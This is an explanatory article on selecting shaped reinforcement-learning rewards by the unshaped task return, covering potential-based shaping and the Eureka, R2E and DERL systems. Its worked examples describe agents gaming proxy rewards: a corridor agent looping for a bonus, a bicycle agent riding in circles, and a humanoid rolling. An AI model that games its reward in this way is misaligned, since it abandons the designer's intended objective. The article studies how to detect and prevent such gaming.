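# Choosing shaped reward functions by the unshaped task return: protection against proxy optimisation, and its cost

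## What does it mean to choose a shaped reward by the unshaped return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Designers often train on one reward and judge the result by another, because the reward that defines the task is too rare to learn from.

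In a small grid maze, an agent starts in one corner, can move in four directions and has 200 steps to find the exit. Each attempt is an episode. The designer sets the reward at 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a successful attempt has a return of 1 and a failed one a return of 0. Most learning algorithms use a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, reaching the exit at step 50 is worth about 0.6 at the start, and a shorter route is worth more.

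This reward describes the task exactly. It is also very hard to learn from, as the arithmetic of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes plain. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a in state s. After every step it revises one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. If every entry starts at zero and r is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so the table does not change however many episodes fail. The first success has to come by luck. If reaching the exit takes one exact sequence of ten moves, random movement finds it about once in a million episodes (4^10 = 1,048,576). A task reward that is zero on almost every step, or for almost every policy, is called sparse.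 Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that rewards which match a task's true measure of success are often sparse, and that for this reason practitioners seldom train on them.

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, a denser reward that the designer adds to the task reward or uses in its place. In the maze, it might give a small reward for each step towards the exit, or for each step without a collision. The table then starts to change at once, but the agent now maximises a different quantity. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the collision case as an example: avoiding obstacles may help an agent reach an exit, but success depends on getting out, and an agent that stands still for 200 steps also avoids every obstacle. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state, does not change the optimal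 policies. Rewards shaped by intuition usually lack that guarantee.

### The two loops

One safeguard is to write several shaped rewards, train a policy on each, and keep the reward whose policy does best at the original task. Call each of these rewards a candidate, f, and the whole set C. Let A stand for the learner, meaning the algorithm together with its settings (α and γ, for instance) and its training budget. The learner turns a candidate into a policy, A(f). Let J be the task return, the total unshaped task reward that a policy earns over an episode, averaged over many episodes because luck plays a part in each. The procedure is then

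chosen f = arg max J(A(f)), over all f in C

The inner loop trains one policy on one candidate reward, and the outer loop scores the finished policies by J and chooses among the candidates. Suppose the maze has three candidates: one rewards steps without a collision, one rewards approaching the exit, and one is the bare task reward. After training, the designer switches off the shaped rewards, runs each policy for 100 episodes and counts exits. If the counts are 0, 93 and 0, the designer chooses the second candidate. The first policy may have earned a perfect score on its own reward, but the designer doesn't use that score in the comparison.

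The learner trains on f and never receives J, which serves only to choose among candidate rewards. J therefore need not meet most of the requirements of a training reward, such as being dense or splitting into per-step rewards. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) scores whole trajectories, for example by the height that a simulated humanoid reaches when it stands up, and averages over 50 of them. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the candidate rewards as program code. The paper defines the task score as something the designer may be able to obtain only by submitting a policy and getting back a number.

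A designer could instead train on a weighted sum of the two rewards, with the weights setting the trade-off between them. For example, reaching the exit might give a reward of 1 and end the episode, while each collision-free step gives 0.01. Without discounting, an agent that exits at step 50 collects 1.5 and one that stays for all 200 steps without colliding collects 2, so an agent that correctly maximises the sum never leaves. Reducing the step reward to 0.001 changes the totals to 1.05 and 0.2, which fixes the problem, but the designer has to know to change the weight.

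A weighted sum can still be a good candidate. Zhang and colleagues describe a random sampler that draws the weights of two reward components from normal distributions. Each draw is one candidate, judged by the task return of the policy trained with it. The sampler is a proposer, the general name for whatever supplies candidates, whether a person, a random draw, an evolutionary search or a language model. The two-loop procedure uses J to choose the weights after training, instead of having the designer fix them in advance as in the plain sum.

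### Fitness and reward

The idea goes back to a question about animals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, wanted to explain why evolution would make play and exploration rewarding when neither feeds the animal. Reinforcement learning took the reward as given and had no account of its origin. They therefore separated two functions. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history of interaction with its environment, as reproductive success would in nature. A reward function r drives the agent's learning during its life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the optimal reward as

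optimal r = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in the set open to agent A

where h is the history that results when A learns from r in an environment drawn at random. This is the two-loop formula with fitness in the place of task return and an average over environments. The definition is relative to A: a reward is optimal for a particular learner, and a different learner may need a different one. The discount factor likewise belongs to the agent and does not enter the fitness, though usage varies here, and Zhang and colleagues do discount their J.

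Singh and colleagues' clearest experiment puts two boxes in the corners of a 6 × 6 grid. A closed box holds food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. Each meal adds one to fitness. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that half can raise its fitness. They searched through 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten (depending on how many boxes were open) and subtracted 0.05 when it was hungry, but only 0.01 when it was hungry beside a half-open box. Because of this smaller penalty, the agent learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and when the food arrived it ate at nearly its full rate from the start. An agent whose reward depended only on eating could begin learning only when the food arrived.

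The fitness function does not include opening boxes, but the search found that opening them was worth rewarding and how large the reward should be. Under some of the other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open more often than under the winning one, but this took time it needed for eating, so those functions scored lower. They are early examples of a spurious proxy, a reward that an agent can increase through behaviour that does not increase the task return.

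If the task reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the task reward, because the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness. This holds for exact expected fitness, but an experimenter has only an average over a finite number of runs (200 sampled environments in the boxes experiment).

### Why the task reward can lose at its own task

An agent can sometimes do better at a task by maximising a reward other than the task reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited memory and computation would maximise the task reward perfectly, so no other reward could improve its performance. A real agent plans only a limited distance ahead or has a wrong model of its environment, and a different reward can partly compensate for these limits.

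They tested this on a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching the farthest worm requires planning eight steps ahead. With eight or more steps, the task reward alone produced the best possible behaviour. With zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the bird did much better with a second reward term that favoured actions it had not taken recently. At some of these depths, adding the term helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

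In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. With the task reward alone, it ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, judging by the reported averages. A bird moving at random ate about 1,200, a bird given the reward that the search selected ate about 14,900, and an agent that could remember which places it had already checked ate about 23,000. The bird with only the task reward probably did so badly because it kept returning to the spot where it had last eaten, and the next worm never appears in the same place. The selected reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, which few designers would have chosen to describe the task of eating worms.

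In the box experiments, a reward of zero for hunger and a reward slightly below zero lead to the same optimal behaviour, so an ideal learner would do equally well with either. But the choice of constant affects Q-learning. With a small penalty for hunger, the estimated values of actions the agent has tried fall below the starting value of untried actions, and the agent moves on to those. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the version without a penalty fell so far behind.

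Sorg and colleagues built most of these environments to expose one limit at a time, and they offer the general claim as a conjecture. They ran one test on a task they had not designed, the acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the tip's height helped at every resolution of the learner's value estimates except the coarsest.

### From exhaustive search to automated proposers

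Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards one by one to study where rewards come from, and did not propose this as an engineering method. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt at a more efficient search with genetic programming, which breeds small programs by mutation and selection. Each program was a reward function, selected by the fitness of the agents that learned from it. On Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld from the 2009 paper, the evolved rewards beat the best result of the exhaustive search, partly because evolution could settle on values between the preset ones. Irrelevant inputs slowed the evolutionary search only a little. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggested that such a search should help most when there are many different environments, when the environment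 changes over time, or when the agent has only a short life in which to learn.

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward during the agent's lifetime instead of training a new agent for each candidate. Most later systems kept the two loops but changed the method of proposing rewards. Ma and colleagues use a language model to propose them, and take their formal definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues.

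### Intended objective, task return, shaped reward

This choice involves three quantities, whose names vary across the literature. The intended objective is what the designer wants. The task return is the measure used to choose the shaped reward, and it may capture the objective only in part. The shaped reward is what the agent learns from. Suppose a designer wants a simulated humanoid to run well. The task return might be the distance it covers, while the shaped reward might combine distance with a bonus for an upright torso and a penalty for energy spent. As Faust and colleagues point out, a humanoid can cover ground by rolling. The outer loop would then record a good task return even though the humanoid was not running well.

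| Work | Name for the score used to choose | Name for the reward used to train |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | fitness | reward |
| Sorg and colleagues | objective return | internal reward |
| Faust and colleagues | task objective | proxy reward |
| Booth and colleagues | task performance metric | reward function |
| Ma and colleagues | fitness function | shaped reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | return under the task reward | shaping reward |

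Most people who choose rewards this way do it by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The sample is small, but they also cite a review of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in which every publication surveyed reported using trial and error. In the routine Faust and colleagues describe, a person starts with a simple reward such as distance travelled, trains the agent, watches the result, then adds a term or changes a weight and trains again until the agent learns and behaves acceptably. The person runs the outer loop, both proposing rewards and judging the results. They try far fewer candidates than a machine would and may change the standard along the way, but by watching the agent they will notice unwanted behaviour such as the humanoid's rolling.

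## How does the choice reject a reward that leads the agent astray?

A corridor with a single goal is small enough to work out by hand where each shaped reward leads. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at every step. Entering cell 10, the goal, pays 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else in the task pays anything, and there is no time limit. The discount factor is 0.99. The first step's reward counts in full and the tenth step's carries a factor of 0.99^9, so an agent that walks straight to the goal has a task return of about 0.914. An agent that never arrives has a task return of 0. (Without discounting the two figures would be 1 and 0, but the discounted ones are easier to set beside the shaped returns below.)

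To help the agent along, the designer wants to add a bonus for getting halfway, to cell 5, and writes three versions of it.

Candidate A pays 0.5 on every entry to cell 5. The direct walk collects the bonus on step 5 and the goal reward on step 10, which comes to

0.5 × 0.99^4 + 0.99^9 ≈ 0.48 + 0.91 ≈ 1.39

But the agent can also step out of cell 5 and back in, over and over, and collect the bonus on every second step:

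0.5 × 0.99^4 × (1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + …) = 0.5 × 0.99^4 / (1 − 0.99^2) ≈ 24.1

An agent that maximises A therefore never reaches the goal.

Candidate B gives the 0.5 bonus only on the first entry. Looping now yields only 0.48, so the direct walk has the higher return. B requires an agent that can observe whether it has already received the bonus. For an agent that sees only its cell number, the same step would give the bonus one time and not the next.

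Candidate C adds 0.495 for entering cell 5 and subtracts 0.5 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 and cancels the bonus exactly. Looping forever therefore returns 0. The direct walk enters and leaves cell 5 once, which also adds nothing, so its return is the 0.914 from reaching the goal.

| Candidate | Shaped return of looping | Shaped return of the direct walk | Best policy under the candidate | Task return of that policy |
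|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 on every entry | 24.1 | 1.39 | loops at cell 5 | 0 |
| B: 0.5 on the first entry | 0.48 | 1.39 | walks to the goal | 0.914 |
| C: 0.495 for entering, −0.5 for leaving | 0 | 0.914 | walks to the goal | 0.914 |

Suppose the learner finds the best policy under each candidate reward. The designer switches the bonuses off, runs the three policies and gets task returns of 0 for A and 0.914 for both B and C. The designer rejects A and can choose either B or C. This works even if the designer never notices the loop, because the task return rewards only arrival, and a looping policy does not arrive. Ranking by shaped return would put A first, with 24.1, and C last.

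### The circling bicycle

Loops like this one have occurred in real experiments. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent gained reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

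*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture that quotes their account, reduces the problem to a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. The extra 3 raises the total for one step forward and one step back from −2 to 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

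An outer loop that counted arrivals at the goal would have given the circling policy a score of zero. It could not have given Randløv and Alstrøm a replacement reward, and with only one candidate it would have had nothing else to choose. The theorem that makes candidate C safe came a year later, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) says the bicycle's failure motivated it.

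### Why candidate C is safe before any test

The two amounts in candidate C follow from one rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In C, the potential is 0.5 in cell 5 and 0 everywhere else. Entering cell 5 therefore adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 to the reward, and leaving it adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

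Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other bonus that depends only on the step the agent takes preserves the optimal policies in every environment, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

Candidate B illustrates the converse, because it works in this corridor but is not guaranteed to work in the next one. Suppose the corridor also extends to the left of the start, and the designer puts the one-off bonus five cells that way. An agent that fetches the bonus first reaches the goal on step 20 and collects a shaped return of 0.48 + 0.99^19 ≈ 1.31, compared with 0.914 for going straight to the goal. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore takes the detour, which lowers its task return to about 0.83.

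The proof of the safe direction is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Along any path s0, s1, …, sN, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(sN) − Φ(s(N−1))] = γ^N · Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same weight and opposite signs, so it cancels. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γ^N · Φ(sN) shrinks to zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order. The identity holds along each path, so it also holds for averages when outcomes are random. In the corridor Φ(s0) is 0, so the shaped returns for C in the table equal the task returns.

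Individual steps around a loop can still earn reward. As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem rules out a net gain from completing the loop, and the bicycle agent was collecting that gain.

Klassen presents another proof, which works on the values of single actions. If Q*(s, a) is the best discounted reward obtainable after taking action a in state s, then

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action in a state, so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls short of the optimum in the shaped problem falls short by the same amount in the original one. This is useful because training seldom ends at the exact optimum.

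### Where an episode ends

If episodes end, the term γ^N · Φ(sN) no longer vanishes, and the agent's actions determine where and when they end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000. The other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the exit whose original reward is 0 for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

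The problem is fixed by giving a potential of 0 to whatever state the episode ends in. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the shaping term normally adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts it on the next step, but after the last step there is no next step on which to subtract it. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, which Grześ had once proposed, doesn't work because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier.

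A time limit also ends an episode. Suppose C used a potential of 2 in cell 5, and the designer cut off every training episode after 15 steps. An agent that loiters and is in cell 5 at the cut-off keeps 2 × 0.99^15 ≈ 1.72, which is more than the goal is worth. Treating the potential as 0 in the state where the episode is cut off removes this gain. Grześ points out that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that only pass through it.

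Klassen states that, without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward. The corridor would not meet this condition, because a looping agent never reaches such a state.

### Restricting the form or testing the policy

A designer can guard against a spurious proxy by restricting the form of the reward, or by allowing any reward and testing the policy it produces. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists both as safe ways to shape, where "safe" means that the shaping does not change the optimal policy or the ordering of policies. Candidate C meets that definition by itself, but candidate A does not meet it even with testing, because testing leaves the reward unchanged. The outer loop makes the procedure as a whole safer by rejecting the policy that A produced.

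Potential-based shaping adds a term to the task reward, so the learner has to receive the task reward at each step, even if that reward is rarely nonzero. The outer loop needs only the task return of each finished policy, but it has to train the policy first. Both methods require the designer to write down a task reward separate from the shaping, and Knox and his colleagues found that researchers often had not. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving they reviewed, 13 used reward shaping. Among the eight of these they could examine fully, none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward that expresses the task and only then adding shaping, if at all.

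Bahrpeyma separates whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from whether the shaped problem is any easier to solve. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem settles the first question but not the second, on which there is much less theory.

Suppose a designer misreads the corridor map and chooses a potential that falls from 1 in cell 0 to 0.1 in cell 9. A step to the right from the start gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.109, while bumping into the wall and staying in cell 0 gives −0.01. The goal is still the best destination in the long run, but these immediate rewards discourage an agent early in training from walking towards it. If the training budget runs out before the agent ever reaches cell 10, the trained policy has a task return of 0.

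Eric Wiewiora described this effect precisely in 2003 for Q-learning with a table. In Bahrpeyma's summary, a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts its table at zero behaves like an unshaped learner whose table starts at Q(s, a) = Φ(s), provided that it chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. A potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is, so learning is faster with a good guess and slower with a bad one. If the designer could set Φ to the true value of each cell, which is 0.99^(9−n) for cell n, then every step towards the goal would give a reward of exactly 0 and every step away would give about −0.02. The agent would find the right direction after trying each action once.

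The true values aren't known before learning, but rough estimates are often easy to make. In one of the gridworlds that Ng, Harada and Russell used, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of moves needed to reach the goal by dividing the number of rows and columns still to cross by 0.8.

### Using both

The simplest way to combine the guards is to have the proposer supply potentials instead of rewards. Every candidate then leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the outer loop picks the potential with which the learner achieves the highest task return within its budget. No candidate can reward a loop like A's, however long training runs, and selecting by score filters out potentials that steer the learner the wrong way. The potential can also change during training. Bahrpeyma describes an extension by Sam Devlin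 and Daniel Kudenko (2012) that allows this, as long as each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives in the next. The theorem does not restrict where the revisions come from, so an outer loop can supply them.

Testing is still worthwhile when every candidate has the safe form, because the form is easy to get slightly wrong. A programmer might leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. With a potential of 5 in cell 5 and a learner that discounts by 0.99, each trip out and back then has a small positive discounted return. Looping forever is worth about 2.4, while walking to the goal is worth about 0.96. The proof no longer applies and the code gives no warning, but a test by task return would give the looping policy a score of zero.

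Published methods have gone wrong too. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any reward that depends on the current step into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group proposed instead to shrink the shaping rewards to zero during training. Candidate A's bonus would then disappear and the goal would again be the best place to go, but the agent would still need time to unlearn the loop.

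Restricting every candidate to the potential-based form excludes some rewards that work well, such as the one that performed best in Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment. That reward penalised hunger less beside a half-open box, which no potential can reproduce. A designer who wants to consider such rewards can put them in the same pool as potential-based ones, but the test by task return is then the only protection against unrestricted candidates that lead the agent astray.

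### How candidate A can pass

So far we have assumed that the learner finds the best policy for each reward. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out, and whether the outer loop rejects reward A can depend on when that happens.

A learner may start with a policy that mostly moves right and seldom turns back. When trained on A, it soon walks through cell 5, reaches the goal and earns a shaped return of 1.39. If training ends there, its task return is 0.914, the same as with B and C, so the designer may well choose A.

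A little more training would have spoiled it. An agent that steps back once and re-enters cell 5 on its way to the goal collects a second bonus, and its shaped return rises from 1.39 to 1.85. Its task return falls only from 0.914 to 0.895, since it arrives two steps late. Another trip raises the shaped return again. The learner is now improving steadily by its own measure, while the goal moves further into the future and finally drops out of the plan. (A learner that wanders at random would probably find the loop before the goal, because the loop is two steps long and the goal lies five cells further on. For that learner the test works as intended.)

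A score of 0.914 is therefore correct for the policy that earned it but poor evidence about reward A, because the outer loop evaluates only the policy that one learner trained on A with one budget. The theorem, by contrast, covers reward C whatever the budget, but a particular policy trained on C may still be useless.

The learner's settings can matter as much as its budget. If A's bonus is reduced to 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, looping from cell 5 is worth about 0.47 and going on to the goal about 0.66, so even a perfect learner walks to the goal and A rightly passes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reward makes looping worth about 5.0 and going to the goal about 0.96. Knox similarly reports experiments in which the reward functions that performed best in one learning context could be suboptimal in another.

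Knox also suggests plotting the shaped and unshaped returns side by side during training, as a debugging aid. On candidate A, the two curves would rise together until the agent reached the goal reliably, then separate. A designer who saw only the final scores of a short run would miss this.

### What the protection depends on

The outer loop can only choose among its candidate rewards, and Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one of them is near-optimal. If instead every candidate were a variant of A and every policy looped, all the task returns would be zero and the formula would still select a winner. The designer should therefore check the winner's score as well as its rank, and should decide before the search what score would be good enough to use.

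The estimate of J also has to be accurate enough for the decision. Nothing in the corridor is random, so one run of a fixed policy gives its exact task return. When outcomes are random, it is still easy to reject a policy that never does the task, but harder to choose between policies with similar task returns. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the worse one will come out ahead in about 7% of comparisons that use 100 episodes per policy. Even an exact J protects the intended objective only to the extent that J measures it.

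Finally, the designer has to deploy the policy that passed the test. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns the best policy together with its reward, so the tested policy is available. A designer might instead keep only the reward and train a fresh agent on it for ten times as long. If candidate A won after a run too short for its agent to find the loop, the fresh agent will find it, and so will an agent that keeps learning from A after deployment. In both cases nobody has scored the resulting policy, so the designer has to measure task return again before relying on it.

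## Have rewards chosen this way beaten hand-made ones in practice?

Rewards chosen by the unshaped task return have beaten hand-made ones in most published comparisons. Nearly all of these comparisons use simulated robots or benchmark tests, though, and a higher score doesn't by itself show that the search filtered out misleading rewards. Most of the evidence discussed here comes from two systems, Eureka and DERL. Eureka, from 2023, is the starting point for much of the current work on rewards written by language models. DERL, from December 2025, trains a small language model to propose rewards for larger models, and its experiments include cases where plausible extra reward terms did harm.

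### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot observes. It provides no example rewards and no template. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each program reports its separate components as well as their total.
2. A standard algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains one policy on each program that runs.
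3. A fitness function F, which comes with the benchmark, scores each policy.
4. The best program goes back into the prompt with a text summary of its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new programs.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, and so trained up to 400 policies for one task. The prompt includes only the best program from the latest round, but the search also saves the best program found so far, so it isn't lost after a bad round.

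F serves as the task return. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, F measures forward progress. For a robot arm that should open a cabinet, F is 1 when the drawer is open past a set point and 0 otherwise. Unlike the learner, GPT-4 receives information about how F changed during training, because the summary lists F's value at several checkpoints next to the value of each reward component.

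These component values help locate a fault that F alone can't explain. In one task, two robot hands have to bring a kettle's spout to a bucket. The benchmark's own reward included a bonus for moving the spout closer, but only while the distances from each hand's fingertips to its handle added up to less than 0.7. The summary showed that the left hand's total averaged 0.88 during training, so the bonus was probably off much of the time. Policies trained on this reward had a success rate of 11%, which rose to 91% after GPT-4 made one round of changes to the reward. On the nine simpler tasks in the study, removing the component values from the summary lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6%.

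GPT-4's explanation of a change can still be wrong. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities. For any speed above 5, its code subtracted

exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only about 0.007 at a speed of 5.5. The program therefore penalised a narrow band of speeds, and the hand could spin the object faster than that with almost no penalty. The new policy scored 10.43, up from 9.29 in the previous round. Each score came from one training run, so the difference may be luck, but the program scored well despite the mistake.

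### The comparison with human rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 required two robot hands to work together, for example to throw and catch an object or open a bottle. The human rewards came with the benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

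Eureka's headline result is that it beat the human rewards on 83% of tasks, but that figure appears to include ties. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on a normalised score:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on F. The human reward scores 1 whenever it does better than training on F, and a method that does no better than training on F scores 0. The ratio becomes very large when the human reward is barely better than training on F. One Eureka reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98. Since F can't exceed 1 on that task, the human reward beat direct training by at most 1/11.98, or about 0.08. The large ratio is therefore partly due to a weak human reward. Ma and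 colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which keeps a few such tasks from dominating the 52%.

The comparison was uneven in both directions. The benchmark designers had tuned the PPO settings to suit the human rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards against F and report the best of its five searches, while each task had only one fixed human reward. The final comparison used five fresh training runs for each reward, so a single lucky run during the search could not decide the result.

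On average, the best rewards from Eureka's first round did worse than the human-written ones, and Eureka overtook them only in later rounds. Writing 32 programs at once also gave worse results than writing 16 in each of two rounds. Much of the gain therefore came from revising the candidates with the best task scores.

All of these improvements are measured by F, which can differ from what a person wants. The kettle task counts as a success when the spout is close enough to the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. In a small study, 20 people compared videos of two running humanoids, one trained with Eureka's best reward according to F and the other with a reward from a version of Eureka in which a person described what to improve. A large majority preferred the second, although it ran a little slower.

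### Good rewards that look unlike the human ones

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had simply reproduced the human rewards in different code. For the Isaac Gym tasks only, they calculated the reward that each program would have given at every step of a training run, then measured the correlation between the two sets of rewards. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. The paper gives no overall figure.

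A few successful rewards correlated negatively with the human reward. One for the hand-turning task had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30.

The cabinet program is less strange than its correlation suggests. It adds three terms: one for bringing the gripper to the handle, one for closing the fingers around it, and one equal to exp(20 × drawer opening). The first two can't exceed 1, and the third is about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where F counts a success. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has a strong incentive to open the drawer.

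A weak correlation therefore does not mean that a reward is a spurious proxy. Two rewards can assign different values to individual steps and still lead to the same behaviour, as with potential-based shaping. A designer who kept only candidates that resembled the human reward would have rejected both of these successful programs.

### Later searches in the same style

Later systems mostly kept Eureka's training and scoring steps and changed how the language model proposes rewards. For example, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *R2E* that when one of Eureka's rounds goes badly, GPT-4 has only that round's best program to build on, even if an earlier one was better. R2E instead keeps the five best programs found so far and shows some of them to the language model in each round.

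After the first round, R2E also divides the 16 new programs in each round among three sets of instructions: "Explorer" instructions to use unfamiliar reward terms, "Guardian" instructions to make small changes that make the best program more stable, and "Evolver" instructions to combine two good programs. Twelve programs in the second round follow the Explorer instructions, but none do by the fifth, when the other two sets are used for eight programs each.

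Chang and colleagues compared the systems on 14 tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max for both. On six Isaac Gym tasks, R2E's average normalised score was 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka and 1 for the human rewards. The score for each task follows from the results they report:

| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.01 |
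| Hovering drone | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| Allegro robot hand turning an object | 1.70 | 2.07 |
| Robot arm opening a cabinet | 3.10 | 8.13 |
| Shadow robot hand turning an object | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Average | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| Average without the cabinet | 1.13 | 1.36 |

More than half of R2E's total comes from the cabinet task, where the success rate was 12% with the human reward, 38% with Eureka and 100% with R2E. That is a large improvement, but R2E's score of 8.13 on this task is so high because the human result was very low. Without the cabinet task, R2E's lead over Eureka falls from 1.03 to 0.23. R2E still beat the human reward on all six tasks, although its lead on the speed-following robot was tiny. It also had the highest average success rate on each of the eight two-handed tasks.

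The results depended heavily on which language model wrote the reward programs. On the last task in the table, the human reward scored 6.94 in the task's own units. Eureka fell short of that with Qwen3-Max (4.93) and beat it with GPT-5.4 (7.90). With a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Eureka scored 0.16 and R2E 0.56. The selection rule was the same in every case, but it could not make up for poor candidates.

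In a two-handed pot-lifting task, every reward in R2E's first round led to a score of zero. R2E kept some of these failures as examples, and the language model, following the Explorer instructions, then wrote a reward that worked. The success came from this new proposal, because the first candidates were tied and could not be ranked by score alone.

These comparisons show that the searches can find rewards that work well, but they are weaker evidence of protection against proxies. A search could beat a hand-made reward because it found better weights or trained more quickly, even if none of its candidates was misleading. A more direct test would include a reward term that can do harm and check how the search handles it.

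### Learning which rewards to propose

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, DERL, uses the same two loops to train language models. An episode might be an attempt to solve a mathematics problem. The natural task reward, which researchers usually call the outcome reward, is then 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

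DERL's candidates are short formulas built from signals that people have already programmed, which Cheng and colleagues call primitives. For mathematics there are four:

- g1 is 1 if the final answer is correct.
- g2 is 1 if the answer is inside the required box.
- g3 is 1 if the response has markers such as "Step 1".
- g4 is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response.

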